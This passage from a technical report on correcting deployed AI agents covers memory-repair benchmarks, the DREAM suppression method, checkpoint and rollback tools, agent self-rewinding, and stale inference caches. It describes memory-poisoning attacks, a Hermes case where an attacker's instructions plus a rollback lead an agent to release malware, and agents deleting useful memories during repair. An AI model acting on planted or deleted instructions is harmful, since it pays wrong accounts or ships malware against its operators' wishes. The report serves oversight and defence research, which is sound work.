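With OpenClaw's own memory and GPT-5.5, for example, unwanted content got into memory in 240 cases, and the agent fully repaired 210 of them (87.5%).

Averaged over the configurations, the unwanted content persisted in 84.2% of cases and led to the specified harm in 50.3%. Among the cases where it persisted, agents achieved selective repair in 56.1%, meaning they removed the unwanted content and kept all the useful memories. They removed the unwanted content in 86.3% but kept all the useful memories in only 62.5%. Agents erred much more often by deleting too much. They removed the unwanted content but lost useful memories in 30.2% of cases, while in 6.4% they kept all the useful memories but also the unwanted content. A test that checked only whether the unwanted content was gone would have put their success rate at 86.3% instead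 of 56.1%.

The table gives the selective repair rate for each configuration, in per cent.

| Memory system | OpenClaw, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw, MiniMax-M3 | OpenClaw, GPT-5.5 | Hermes, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hermes, MiniMax-M3 | Hermes, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness's own | 46.3 | 70.2 | 87.5 | 37.1 | 47.3 | 51.2 |
| Mem0 | 35.1 | 65.2 | 86.0 | 31.8 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Mem0-Graph | 38.8 | 55.7 | 86.7 | 32.2 | 55.2 | 35.0 |
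| A-MEM | 87.6 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 21.2 | 48.9 | 24.0 |

Chen, Xie and colleagues report their largest difference between memory systems, 41.3 percentage points, when they replaced OpenClaw's own memory with A-MEM and kept DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model. In Hermes, the same replacement lowered the rate by about 16 points, so A-MEM isn't always better.

The harness sometimes mattered even more. GPT-5.5 with A-MEM repaired 93.3% of cases in OpenClaw and 24.0% in Hermes, though the memory system was nominally the same. The adapter code that connects A-MEM to each harness may explain part of the gap, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Operators therefore can't assume that a repair rate measured in one harness will hold in another.

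The figures are a limited guide to how a real correction would go. The Forget request doesn't name the unwanted memory, so the agent has to find it first. An accounts manager who points to the Harlow note would probably get a better result. Differences of a few points also mean little, because each case ran only once per configuration and most of the decisions were made by a judge model that agreed with two human annotators about 91% of the time.

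### Why the benchmark ignores what the agent reports

An agent that reports deleting the Harlow note may have deleted the wrong record, or only one of two records that together contain the instruction. MemSecBench therefore compares the store's contents before and after the repair. It keeps delete commands and the agent's statements for auditing, but neither is enough for a pass.

The comparison is based on meaning, not exact wording. A bad memory counts as repaired if the agent rewrites it correctly or clearly marks it as invalid. A useful memory still counts as preserved if its content has moved to another record. An agent can't score well by clearing the whole store, because that passes the removal test but always fails the preservation test.

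Selective repair is difficult when wrong and correct memories overlap. In one case, a community group's agent has learned that it may send partner organisations the names of adult volunteers without asking each person again. The agent has to remove this exception but keep the correct rule, which is to ask again. Both memories concern the same volunteers and task, so deleting everything about sharing names would also delete that rule.

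Checking the store also has limits. MemSecBench can't examine hidden caches, and a preserved memory is useless if the agent never retrieves it. The benchmark doesn't repeat the Execute task after the repair, so it measures whether the agent restored its state but not whether its behaviour changed.

### Do errors disappear as memory is updated?

Some false items disappear when a system summarises and reorganises its memories, but many survive. When Xu and colleagues added a summarising step before storage, 61% to 64% of the planted preferences survived, compared with 97% to 100% without the step. Every preference that survived still changed the agent's choice of tool.

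That filter isn't much of a safeguard, because a summariser can't reliably distinguish false statements from true ones. The compaction studies found that summaries also dropped users' rules, so the same step could lose a correction and keep the error. Wang, Yang and colleagues found that attacks using false content designed to survive extraction and rewriting can reach success rates of up to 95%. They note that rewriting tends to leave names unchanged, so an accidental error about a named supplier might also survive, though they didn't test accidental errors.

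Time alone doesn't seem to fix a stored error either. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a stored preference still controlled the agent's choice of tool after more than 30 rounds of other work. Organisations using Claude can set a retention period that deletes memories that haven't been updated for a set time, but a false item that the assistant keeps updating may never expire. None of these experiments tracks an error as memories are merged over months, which would matter most for a long-running agent.

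### DREAM: fading suspect memories

Some researchers want the memory system to find and suppress bad items itself. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, propose a method called DREAM that gives each memory a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1. When a request $q$ arrives, the system ranks memories by

$$\text{score}(q, m_i) = w_i \cos(v_q, v_i)$$

where $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of the request and the memory, and the cosine measures how similar they are. A memory with a weight near zero stays in the store but almost never reaches the context.

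To set the weights, DREAM periodically adds a little random noise to each embedding, producing $\tilde v_i$, and measures how much it has changed. With $s_i = \cos(\tilde v_i, v_i)$ and $\bar v$ the average of all the embeddings, each memory gets a stability score:

$$R_i = s_i + \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{s_i - \cos(\tilde v_i, \bar v)}{\tau}\right) + e^{2(s_i - 1)}$$

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharply it does so. DREAM treats a memory as suspect if its score is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. It multiplies the memory's weight by $e^{-\lambda_i}$, where $\lambda_i$ grows when the memory is repeatedly suspect and shrinks if it has helped with successful tasks. Memories that pass the check and have a good record of usefulness move back towards a weight of 1.

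In reported tests on an agent that uses GPT-5.4-mini to answer questions about hospital records, DREAM cut the retrieval rate of planted memories from 100% to 2.1%. Accuracy on normal questions rose from 70.8% to 85.0%. The success rate of a second kind of attack, which enters through ordinary-looking queries, fell from 90.7% to 1.6%.

The method may not work as well for ordinary errors, because the formula doesn't use a memory's content. Liu, Liang and colleagues describe the last term as a measure of semantic coherence, but it ranks the memories in exactly the same order as $s_i$. The noise is equally strong in every direction, so on average $s_i$ depends only on the length of the embedding. The middle term adds the memory's position relative to the rest of the store. These signals may expose content that an attacker has optimised for retrieval. But a note with the wrong account number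 for Harlow would have nearly the same embedding as a note with the right one, so DREAM would have little basis for telling them apart.

The results also look sensitive to the settings. In the hospital agent, removing the last term and using the other two together raised the retrieval rate of planted memories from 2.1% to 81.8%, yet using either of those two alone kept it below 4%. It is hard to see why they would work separately but fail together. In a general question-answering agent, increasing one parameter from 15 to 25 cut accuracy from 61.2% to 32.4%. With a different retrieval method, the attack rate at that agent's reasoning stage was still 34% with GPT-5.4-mini and 75% with Claude Haiku 4.5, although no more than 2% of attacks succeeded end to end.

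DREAM could suppress good memories too. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of memories fall below the threshold at each check, even in a store with no errors. A memory recovers only if it has also proved useful. DREAM could suppress the manager's rule about new bank accounts, which rarely applies, before the agent needs it.

Lowering a weight has one advantage over deletion, in that an operator can reverse it. But it wouldn't count as a repair under MemSecBench, because the false item remains in the store. Lowering the weight would also have no effect in a system that puts every memory into the context without ranking them. DREAM seems most useful for finding suspicious items that someone can then review.

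### What each remedy loses

Suppose the invoice agent's memory held 288 correct notes at eight in the morning and gained 12 during the day, three of which contain the wrong account number for Harlow (invented figures).

| Remedy | Good notes lost | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wiping everything | 297 | Permission to clear the store |
| Restoring the eight o'clock version | 9 | A saved version from before the error |
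| Selective repair, if it works | 0 | A way to find all three wrong notes |

Wiping is the only one of these methods that doesn't require the overseer to know what went wrong or when. But the error may return if the system can relearn it from sources the wipe left alone, such as old chats in ChatGPT. Wiping also removes correct rules and earlier corrections the agent had saved, so the agent could repeat mistakes that somebody had already fixed.

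Restoring an earlier version erases more good notes the longer an error goes unnoticed. The manufacturer loses nine good notes after one day, but would lose three months' worth after three months. Restoring also brings back any older errors that people have corrected since that version was saved.

Selective repair loses the least when it succeeds. In MemSecBench, however, the unwanted content remained in about 14% of cases, and agents lost at least one useful memory in about 38%. An operator who can read the store can reduce both risks by saving a copy first, comparing it with the repaired store, and restoring any useful notes that have disappeared. Replacing the wrong number with the confirmed one also helps, because a search for Harlow's account then finds the right answer. The operator should keep the copy where the agent can't search it, because it still contains the wrong number and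 perhaps personal data that the law requires the operator to delete.

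## What do checkpoints and rollback tools restore?

Restoring a checkpoint removes unwanted content instead of asking a model to ignore it, so it avoids the main weakness of verbal corrections. Current tools mostly restore what they saved, but each saves only part of the state, and the restored part may not fit the rest. In the largest test so far, about two thirds of rollbacks left something the task depended on inconsistent with the checkpoint. An overseer also has to decide how far back to go, which is hard when an error is discovered late.

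### Three recovery boundaries

Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems with checkpoints and sorted them by what the checkpoints can restore. Some save the framework's state, meaning the conversation and the agent's progress through its task. Others save the files in the agent's workspace. The broadest save a whole sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and running programs. Their table also includes Replit, a service for building apps, whose checkpoints don't fit neatly into one category.

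| Tool | What it saves | When | What a rollback leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results, next steps | After each round of steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | Task progress and outputs, agents' memory | After each completed task, by default | Files and running programs |
| Claude Code | Conversation, files changed with its editing tools | Before each user prompt | Most changes made by shell commands or subagents |
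| Cline | Task history, all workspace files | After file edits and terminal commands | Running programs, files elsewhere |
| Hermes | Project files | Before file edits and destructive commands, if switched on | Most of the conversation, files over 10 MB |
| E2B | The sandbox's files and memory, including running programs | When the developer requests it | Everything outside the sandbox |
| Replit | Files, settings, conversation, agent memory, database | At development milestones | The database, unless the user includes it |

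None of these tools can undo effects on outside services such as banks, which need other remedies.

**Framework state.** LangGraph arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps, each of which might call a model or a tool. When a developer restores a checkpoint, LangGraph skips the steps before it and reruns the later ones. The rerun steps repeat their model calls and requests to outside services, according to *Checkpointers*, a guide from LangGraph's maker, LangChain.

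Developers can also edit the saved state before continuing, which is closer to selective repair than a plain rollback is. LangGraph treats the edit like the output of an ordinary step, so if the developer set up a field to accumulate values, LangGraph adds the correction alongside the wrong value instead of replacing it. The unedited checkpoint also stays in the history.

CrewAI runs teams of agents through a series of tasks. CrewAI's *Checkpointing* describes checkpoints as a way to resume after a failure without re-running completed work. This suits recovery from a crash, when the completed work is probably fine, better than correction, when that work may be wrong. For example, if an agent recorded a false account number in a completed task, resuming from the latest checkpoint would skip that task and keep the number. Some checkpoints may also be missing, because CrewAI logs an error when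 a write fails but lets the agent continue.

**Workspace files.** Claude Code can restore the files, the conversation or both. It tracks only the changes the agent makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic therefore warns that rewinding can't undo changes made by shell commands (instructions to the operating system), unless an editing tool had also changed the same file. Rewinding usually doesn't undo edits by subagents (helper agents that the main agent starts), and it skips files that are links to other files. A single prompt can start hours of work, and the user can't rewind to a point partway through.

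Developers who build their own agents with Anthropic's Agent SDK get a narrower tool, which rewinds files but, according to Anthropic, not the conversation. They have to turn file checkpoints on.

Cline, another coding agent, copies every file in the workspace, so its checkpoints include changes made by shell commands. Like Claude Code, it can restore the files and the conversation separately.

When a user rolls back, Hermes restores the files but undoes only the latest turn of the conversation. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* says this makes the agent's context match the restored files, but that is true only when the user goes back one turn. After a rollback of ten turns, the conversation still describes nine turns of work that are no longer in the files.

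Hermes also tries to protect people's edits by skipping, by default, any file whose contents differ from what its editing tools last wrote. As documented, this rule would also protect changes the agent made with shell commands. To remove those changes, an overseer would probably need the full restore, which overwrites people's edits too.

E2B can save a whole sandbox. It briefly pauses the sandbox and copies its files and memory together, including running programs. In the invoice example, this would capture the supplier spreadsheet and the reconciliation script that had already loaded it. E2B restores a snapshot by creating a new sandbox, so the overseer also has to shut down the old one.

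Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes a checkpoint as a complete snapshot of the app, but by default a rollback leaves the database unchanged. Because the rollback does return the agent's conversation and memory to the earlier point, the agent may then remember an outdated database layout. Users can include the development database in the rollback, but they have to restore the production database, which holds the live app's data, separately.

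### Restored parts that don't fit together

Wu and colleagues represent the system after a rollback as a combination of three kinds of state:

$$\hat{X} = \big( \{s_i\}_{i \in K},\; \{u_j\}_{j \notin K},\; W_{\text{now}} \big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the saved state of component $i$ inside the recovery boundary $K$, $u_j$ is the state of component $j$ outside it, and $W_{\text{now}}$ is the outside world at the time of the rollback. A component outside $K$ can be newer than the checkpoint because it kept running, or older, for instance if a crash forced a workspace to restart from its original template. The combined state may therefore be one that the system could never have reached by running normally.

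Five kinds of failure can follow:

- **Incomplete internal state.** The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs. For example, the agent remembers approving a settings file, but a crash has replaced that file with an older version.
- **Inconsistent checkpoint.** The restored components come from different moments, such as a conversation from after a software test and files from before the fix that the test checked.
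- **External mismatch.** The restored state relies on something outside that has since changed. An agent might send confidential documents to a saved list of employees, one of whom has left.
- **Unbound replay.** The agent repeats a step and gets a different result, but an approval given for the original result still counts.
- **Unrecorded external effect.** The rollback erases the agent's record of an outside action but not the action's effect.

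To measure how common these failures are, Wu and colleagues ran 347 tasks on each of five frameworks (1,735 runs in total), using DeepSeek-v4 as the model. The tasks included configuring systems, writing software and querying databases. After each run, they restored one randomly chosen checkpoint with the framework's own tools and checked for each kind of failure. The table shows the percentage of runs with at least one such failure.

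| Failure | All | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | 67.2 | 86 | 95 | 73 | 82 | 0 |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | 28.2 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 72 | 0 |
| External mismatch | 11.4 | 29 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 16 |
| Unbound replay | 67.7 | 66 | 80 | 63 | 79 | 50 |
| Unrecorded external effect | 2.3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.3 |

These figures count hazards, not actual harm. The test was broad, since a mismatch counted if it involved anything that could change the task's outcome. The figure for unbound replay is especially hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues counted any relevant difference between the original run and a repeat. An overseer who rolls back to correct an error wants the agent to do something different, and the difference is dangerous only if an old approval carries over to the new result. Unrecorded external effects are probably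 rare here because few of the tasks acted on outside services, and they would be much more common for an agent that pays invoices.

Still, the hazards can lead to real failures. Wu and colleagues picked 30 of the confirmed cases, tried to exploit each with malicious instructions, and succeeded every time.

E2B had neither of the first two failures because it copies everything in the sandbox at a single moment, which makes the copy complete and consistent. LangGraph and CrewAI also avoid inconsistent checkpoints because each saves its own state at a fixed point in the work, but they leave out files. Hermes and Cline include files but can restore them to a different point from the conversation.

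E2B can still have internal failures in some deployments. If the harness keeps the conversation or persistent memory on another computer, a sandbox snapshot will leave them out, and both kinds of mismatch can return. E2B also has no automatic snapshot schedule, so Wu and colleagues took a snapshot after every tool call. An operator who takes them less often would have fewer points to return to. For these reasons, Wu and colleagues caution against reading the table as a security ranking.

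### How an approval outlives what it approved

Wu and colleagues reproduced the malware example from earlier in Hermes, with an agent that followed release instructions written by an attacker:

1. The agent starts to clean an infected code repository. Hermes saves a checkpoint just before the first edit, so the checkpoint contains the malware.
2. The agent removes the malware. A trusted scanner checks the clean files, and the agent records a pass.
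3. A later step fails because a file is missing, and the user rolls back to the checkpoint.
4. Hermes restores the infected files. It undoes only the latest turn of the conversation, so the record of the pass remains.
5. The agent treats the scan as complete and releases the malware.

The scanner correctly passed the files it checked, and nobody tampered with the checkpoint, but the rollback then replaced those files. An attacker set up the conditions in this case, though an ordinary user could create the same mismatch between the scan result and the files by restoring them to a point before a fix.

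Overseers can reduce this risk by treating every test result and approval as expired after a rollback, and repeating the checks before the agent continues. They can also record which version of a file each approval covers, so that software can detect a mismatch. Wu and colleagues recommend this kind of precision more generally. They found 1,357 vague references in the agents' saved states, such as "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times), whose meaning can change when someone restores the state later. After a rollback, a note that an agent has "checked the current supplier list" is much less useful than one that gives the list's date.

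### Agents that rewind themselves

A possible solution to mismatched restores is to save the conversation and the files together. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that does this at every model call. Each checkpoint is a pair

$$d_t = (c_t, s_t)$$

where $c_t$ is the agent's context and $s_t$ the state of its workspace files. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can request a list of earlier checkpoints and choose one. It also has to write a note about the failed attempt, covering things like ideas that turned out to be wrong. The system restores both parts of the checkpoint, adds all the notes written so far to the context, and lets the agent continue from there.

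Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. When the agent submitted its work, a program reported the first requirement the work did not meet. A run ended in failure if five submissions in a row failed on the same requirement. The table gives the final percentage success rates, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | After a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
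|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The agent keeps working from the current state | 62.2 | 33.7 |
| Restart | The agent starts again with a record of past failures | 78.0 | 43.1 |
| Safety review | The agent continues, but another model can block its actions | 34.1 | 36.2 |
| AgentRewind | The agent can continue or go back to an earlier checkpoint | 87.8 | 51.2 |

The advantage over restarting with GPT-5.4 mini could be due to chance, but the other gains in the table are statistically significant. When both methods started from the same 50 failed runs, AgentRewind completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for continuing.

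One task shows why rewinding helped. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and then catalogue some files without changing six that were deliberately damaged. In the run without rewinding, it repaired the library but ran the cataloguing program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the damaged files, and it couldn't recreate them exactly. The restarting agent got the original files back each time but lost its repairs, and it failed in 26 attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake, went back to just before the cataloguing step, and finished the task with its repairs intact.

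Partial restores did much worse than full ones. When Zhuang and colleagues restored both the conversation and the files, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time. Its success rate was 43.9% when they restored only the conversation and 65.9% when they restored only the files, compared with 62.2% when it continued without a restore. Claude Code and Cline offer both kinds of partial restore, but these results suggest that users should restore both parts unless they are confident that one is still correct.

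AgentRewind restores the workspace folder, but it leaves files with secrets as they are and can't reverse anything that happened outside the workspace.

### What self-rewinding means for an overseer

AgentRewind is designed to help agents finish tasks, and success on these tasks is only loosely related to whether a person can correct the agent. The agent decides when to go back, and in the tests a program signalled when something was wrong. An invoice agent with a false account number might get no such signal, and so have no reason to go back, because the bank accepts the payments.

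The agent also decides how far to go back, which could undo a correction. Suppose the accounts manager gives the agent Harlow's real account number at step 50, and the agent later rewinds to step 40 for an unrelated reason. The correction is no longer in the context unless the agent mentioned it in its note. Moving the correction to the system prompt may not help, because AgentRewind restores the messages exactly as they were at the checkpoint, which would include the old system prompt. The harness would need to add current corrections again after every rewind, much as Chen's pinning method does after every summary.

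The note creates a further problem because AgentRewind inserts it as a system message, which gives text written by the agent the highest priority. That priority is useful if the note is accurate, and notes clearly matter for performance, since GPT-5.4's success rate without them was only 51.2%. But if the agent still treats the false account number as correct and includes it in the note, the number would survive the rollback and gain the authority of a system message. An operator could reduce the risk by giving notes a lower priority, or by having a person check them when the stakes are high.

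Zhuang and colleagues tested none of these situations, so it is unclear how often they would arise. The design could also be useful to an overseer. It logs each abandoned attempt, so a rewind doesn't hide what the agent did. The same software could let a person, rather than the agent, choose the checkpoint and write the note, which would make it a fairly good correction tool.

### Finding the right restore point

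The best restore point is the last checkpoint before the error entered, because a later one still contains the error and an earlier one discards good work. But errors often enter long before anyone notices them.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced where errors began in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. Rolling back from the end of a typical failed run to just before the error would discard about four fifths of the work.

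An overseer can also easily roll back too few steps. For 88 of the runs, other researchers had already labelled the step they considered the decisive mistake. In 37 of these, Wang, Wen and colleagues traced the error to an earlier step, usually because the agent's plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption. Restoring to just before the labelled step would have kept that assumption.

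The exact figures are uncertain because Claude did the annotation, and no humans repeated it to measure agreement. The origin Claude marked was within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs, which is reasonable support for its annotations given that the two labels answer slightly different questions. Most of the systems are also older, and none of the runs changed anything in a shared or third-party service.

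Agents could often have noticed these errors sooner. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the false belief or bad plan. The agent typically changed its next action but kept the belief behind it.

Models are also unreliable at finding the faulty step afterwards. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the decisive step in only 14.2%. On another benchmark, the best of six frontier models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of runs. A model's suggestion can help an overseer decide where to look first, but the overseer should check it before discarding hours of work.

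The search is easier if the overseer knows what the error looks like. LangChain documents how to list a run's checkpoints and filter them by their contents, so a developer could look for the first one that contains the wrong account number. If an error stays in every checkpoint after it first appears, the overseer can repeatedly check the middle checkpoint and discard half the range, which takes about nine checks for 400 checkpoints. Compaction can make this method fail by removing the text that reveals the error while its effects remain, and a bad plan may contain no such text.

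Some tools let an overseer easily undo a rollback to the wrong checkpoint. Nous Research designed Hermes to save the current files before each rollback, and Replit lets users move forward again to a later checkpoint. But a tool may no longer have the checkpoint the overseer needs. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Hermes keeps 20 checkpoints per project by default. LangGraph, Cline and E2B set no default limit.

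Even a perfectly chosen restore point may not be enough to fix a failed run. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have worked in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would probably have repeated it. They didn't re-run the agents to confirm this, but it fits with the importance of notes in AgentRewind, because an agent that returns to an earlier state with no new information may well make the same choice again.

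The accounts manager could restore the invoice agent to its state at one minute before nine, before it had seen the wrong account number. But the email from Harlow would still be in the mailbox, and the agent would read it again. Before letting the agent continue, the manager would have to remove the email or add Harlow's confirmed account number to the restored context.

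## Can deleted context survive where the operator cannot see it?

An operator who rolls an agent back will usually check the result by reading the transcript. On some servers, the model can still condition on text that was removed from the transcript, because the server has kept that text's KV cache. Researchers have shown this only on open-weight models that they ran themselves, and the most common high-volume servers avoid it by design. Hosted services have a more ordinary version of the problem, because they store conversations, summaries and reasoning that operators can only partly read or edit.

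### How removed text stays in the cache

Suppose the manufacturer runs its invoice agent on its own server. The conversation is 1,000 tokens long, and the server caches its keys and values under a session handle, an identifier the application uses to resume the conversation. The agent tries a step that involves reading the Harlow email, which adds 300 tokens to the conversation and the cache. The accounts manager rejects the step, and the application deletes those 300 tokens from its transcript. To save time, it sends the server only the handle and the next instruction, which is 40 tokens long.

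The model conditions on 1,040 tokens if the server has trimmed or rebuilt its cache, and on 1,340, including the email, if it hasn't. The application sends the same 40 tokens either way, so its logs look identical.

This is an integrity failure, because the state the model uses no longer matches the record that should define it. It can happen without anyone tampering with the server, and the cache will preserve an honest mistake as well as a malicious instruction.

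### The same request with a different cache

Zhang and Yang gave a model identical tokens and varied only the cache. This ruled out leftover text in the request as the reason an agent acts on removed text. Their agent had to send a confidential document. The system prompt named the approved recipient, and a rejected branch of the conversation named a different one.

They tested seven open-weight models with 3.8 to 36 billion parameters, each on nine cases. All seven were dense, meaning that they use all their weights for every token. The wrong name came from a document, a tool result or a user message, and the wording ranged from a plain statement to an order.

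| Version | What the cache already covers | What the model then reads | Wrong recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained cache | Instructions, task, rejected branch | Final request | 25/63 |
| Rebuilt cache | Instructions, task | The same final request | 0/63 |
| Cold restart | Nothing | Instructions, task, final request | 0/63 |
| Text never deleted | Nothing | Instructions, task, rejected branch, final request | 25/63 |

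The rebuilt cache isolates the effect of the retained cache, because the final request was identical in both versions in all 63 cases and didn't contain the wrong name. In the last row, the models failed in the same 25 cases as with the retained cache, so deleting the branch from the transcript had made no difference to the decision.

A longer cache also shifts the position of everything after it, which might have affected the result. To check this, Zhang and Yang overwrote only the wrong name in the rejected branch with the same number of neutral tokens. Failures fell from 25 to zero, so the name was responsible. The name caused failures even without an order. Plain statements caused 7 failures in 21 cases, and orders caused 10.

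Phi-3.5-mini and GLM-4-9B failed all nine cases, Granite-3.3-8B failed six, Qwen2.5-14B failed one, and the other three models failed none. In a version about payments, the four models that failed at least one of these cases made the wrong choice in 28 of 36 cases.

These rates are weak evidence of how often a stronger model would fail. On the other hand, the system prompt always contained the right answer, so the models had something to rely on. If the deleted email were the only text that gave an account number for Harlow, even a model that did well in this test might use that number.

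Zhang and Yang added a system instruction telling five of the models to ignore anything from a rejected branch. Failures fell from 25 to 14 out of 45 cases, but GLM-4-9B still failed all nine of its cases. Nothing in the cache marked the branch as rejected, so the model had no reliable way to tell which text the instruction covered.

### Rolling back through LangGraph

Zhang and Yang then repeated the test with LangGraph, whose checkpoints save the conversation but not the server's cache. They used LangGraph's own rollback function to return to the checkpoint before the decision and drop the rejected branch. In every case, this removed the wrong name from LangGraph's saved state, but the agent still chose the wrong recipient in 25 of 45 cases across five models. When Zhang and Yang made the rollback code rebuild the cache as well, there were no failures.

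LangGraph worked correctly, as its developers have never promised that it would manage a server's cache. Zhang and Yang had connected it to software that keeps a cache for each session. Many agent frameworks avoid the fault by re-sending the whole conversation every time. The result shows that correctly rolling back the transcript isn't always enough to remove deleted context, but it doesn't show that most LangGraph agents have this problem.

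However, Hugging Face's transformers, a widely used library for running open-weight models, documents this cache reuse as a way to speed up conversations. A developer who follows that method and implements "reject" by deleting messages from a list will introduce the fault without doing anything unusual.

### Restoring state and restoring behaviour

Zhang and Yang define the difference between restored state and restored behaviour formally. Let $L^*$ be the transcript the application has kept, $Z(L^*)$ the keys and values the model would compute by reading that transcript from scratch, and $Z'$ the ones it has after the rollback. The rollback has restored the attended state if

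$$Z' = Z(L^*)$$

Now let $f(Z, x)$ be the action the model takes, such as the account it pays, when it has state $Z$ and reads input $x$. The rollback has restored behaviour if

$$f(Z', x) = f(Z(L^*), x) \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

where $X$ contains every input that leads to an action the overseer wants to protect.

The first condition implies the second because a model that always picks its most likely token will take the same action given the same state and input. With random sampling, the probabilities match instead. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can take the same action in two different states. The three models that never chose the wrong recipient in the tests still had the rejected branch in their caches. Zhang and Yang warn that a new prompt or further training could remove a model's resistance while the stale cache is still there.

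Whoever runs the server can check the state without relying on the model's behaviour. In the invoice example, the cache covers 1,300 tokens before the new instruction arrives, while the transcript has only 1,000. This mismatch is a clear sign of a fault, though matching lengths wouldn't prove that the contents match.

### Which systems have the fault

The fault can occur only if an application or server keeps a session's cache through a rollback and then adds new tokens to it. It doesn't occur on servers that match their cache against the text of each request. vLLM and SGLang, two common programs for serving models to many users, work this way. Given the full 1,040-token request, they would reuse the cache entries for the first 1,000 tokens and compute the rest. The email's entries might remain in memory for a while, but the model wouldn't use them.

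The server in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, keeps a cache for each session but trims it to the part that matches the new request. The server has the fault only if an application saves a session's cache and restores it after the rollback.

Zhang and Yang based this classification on public documentation, so it assumes the servers work as designed. They cite Zhao and colleagues, who tested serving software and found bugs that let stale cache entries affect later requests.

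Zhang and Yang list closed commercial providers as unknown because outsiders can't observe these providers' caches, and the two researchers chose not to probe them. Their study therefore provides no evidence either way about the hosted models that most overseers use.

### Clearing a stale cache

Three repairs worked in every case Zhang and Yang tried. The server can rebuild the cache from the kept transcript, cut it back to the transcript's length, or restore a copy from before the rejected branch. Clearing the cache for the whole server also works, but every other user then has to wait while the server rebuilds theirs. Extrapolating from measurements on one system, Zhang and Yang estimate that on a server with 64 users, rebuilding one session adds about 0.1 seconds of delay and clearing everything adds about 6.5 seconds in total.

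Cutting the cache back works only because the rejected branch is at the end. If the operator deletes an email from the middle of a day's conversation, the keys and values of later text may still carry information from it, because the model computed them while attending to the email. Zhang and Yang cite a finding by Li that editing the original passage can fail for this reason. The safe approach is to recompute everything after the deleted text.

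### What hosted services keep

Apart from the cache, providers store other state, and they document much of it.

An application that uses OpenAI's service can send only the new message and name the stored conversation or previous response that it continues. OpenAI charges for all the earlier input tokens in a chain of responses, so an unexpectedly high token count is one sign that a request includes more history than the operator intended. An operator can use the commands in OpenAI's *Items* to list the items in a stored conversation and read or delete each one. But OpenAI's *Conversations* warns that deleting a conversation doesn't delete its items. Starting a new conversation would keep the old items out of the model's context, but an operator who needs to erase them should probably delete each one before deleting the conversation, because the command for deleting an item requires the conversation's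 ID.

Google's Interactions API stores each exchange by default, for 55 days on the paid tier and one day on the free tier. Developers can delete an exchange sooner only if they know its ID, so any exchange whose ID they didn't record stays stored until that period ends.

A correction may not last as long as the error it is meant to fix. Both companies provide a field for top-level instructions that apply only to the request that includes them. If the operator puts Harlow's correct account number there, the application has to send it again with every request, because the wrong number stays in the stored conversation. With OpenAI, the application can instead put the correction in a developer message, which stays in the history.

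An encrypted summary can contain more than the conversation. The one described in xAI's *Context Compaction* also preserves system prompts, attached files and earlier reasoning, so an outdated system prompt may persist in it after the operator has written a new one. OpenAI's automatic compaction also saves the definitions of tools added during the conversation, and these survive repeated compaction. xAI tells developers they can safely drop the original messages after compaction, but an operator who does so has nothing to rebuild from if the summary contains an error. Anthropic lets developers write the summary with their own code, which produces ordinary text they can read and edit.

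Anthropic and OpenAI encrypt the full reasoning they return, so operators can't search it for a wrong account number. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, developers can see only a summary of the reasoning.

Anthropic's service now checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model produced it. If so, the service returns an error, or drops the block if the developer has chosen that option. Anthropic added the check to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, but it also prevents reasoning based on a deleted passage from outlasting the deletion. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other recent models, it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, so developers using those models through older accounts still have to remove the reasoning themselves.

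Switching models can hide old reasoning temporarily. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so Anthropic leaves it out of requests to Opus. The reasoning comes back when the application switches back to Fable. An operator who tests a correction on Opus therefore hasn't tested it with the old reasoning that Fable will receive.

### What a complete rollback has to clean

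In November 2026, Shah and Kathrotia set out what a harness should record whenever it moves or restores an agent's state. In their account, a complete rollback covers five things:

- **Environment.** The harness restores files, processes and other local state to the chosen point.
- **Working context.** It removes the abandoned turns from the model's prompt.
- **Session history.** It removes those turns from the stored transcript too, or marks them so that nothing can reload them later.
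- **Persistent memory.** It undoes any uncommitted writes.
- **KV cache.** The inference server restores a matching copy of its cache or rebuilds it.

Some records should not be rolled back. Shah and Kathrotia keep approvals, the number of times the agent has used each one, and the audit log in a separate store that the agent can't change. Otherwise a rollback could erase the record that the agent had already used a manager's approval for a payment, and the agent could use it again.

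For each rollback, the harness records which saved versions of the environment, transcript and memory it restored, and which cache and session on the server go with them. It also records which outside effects have already happened. A simple program can then check that the identifiers match, without using a model.

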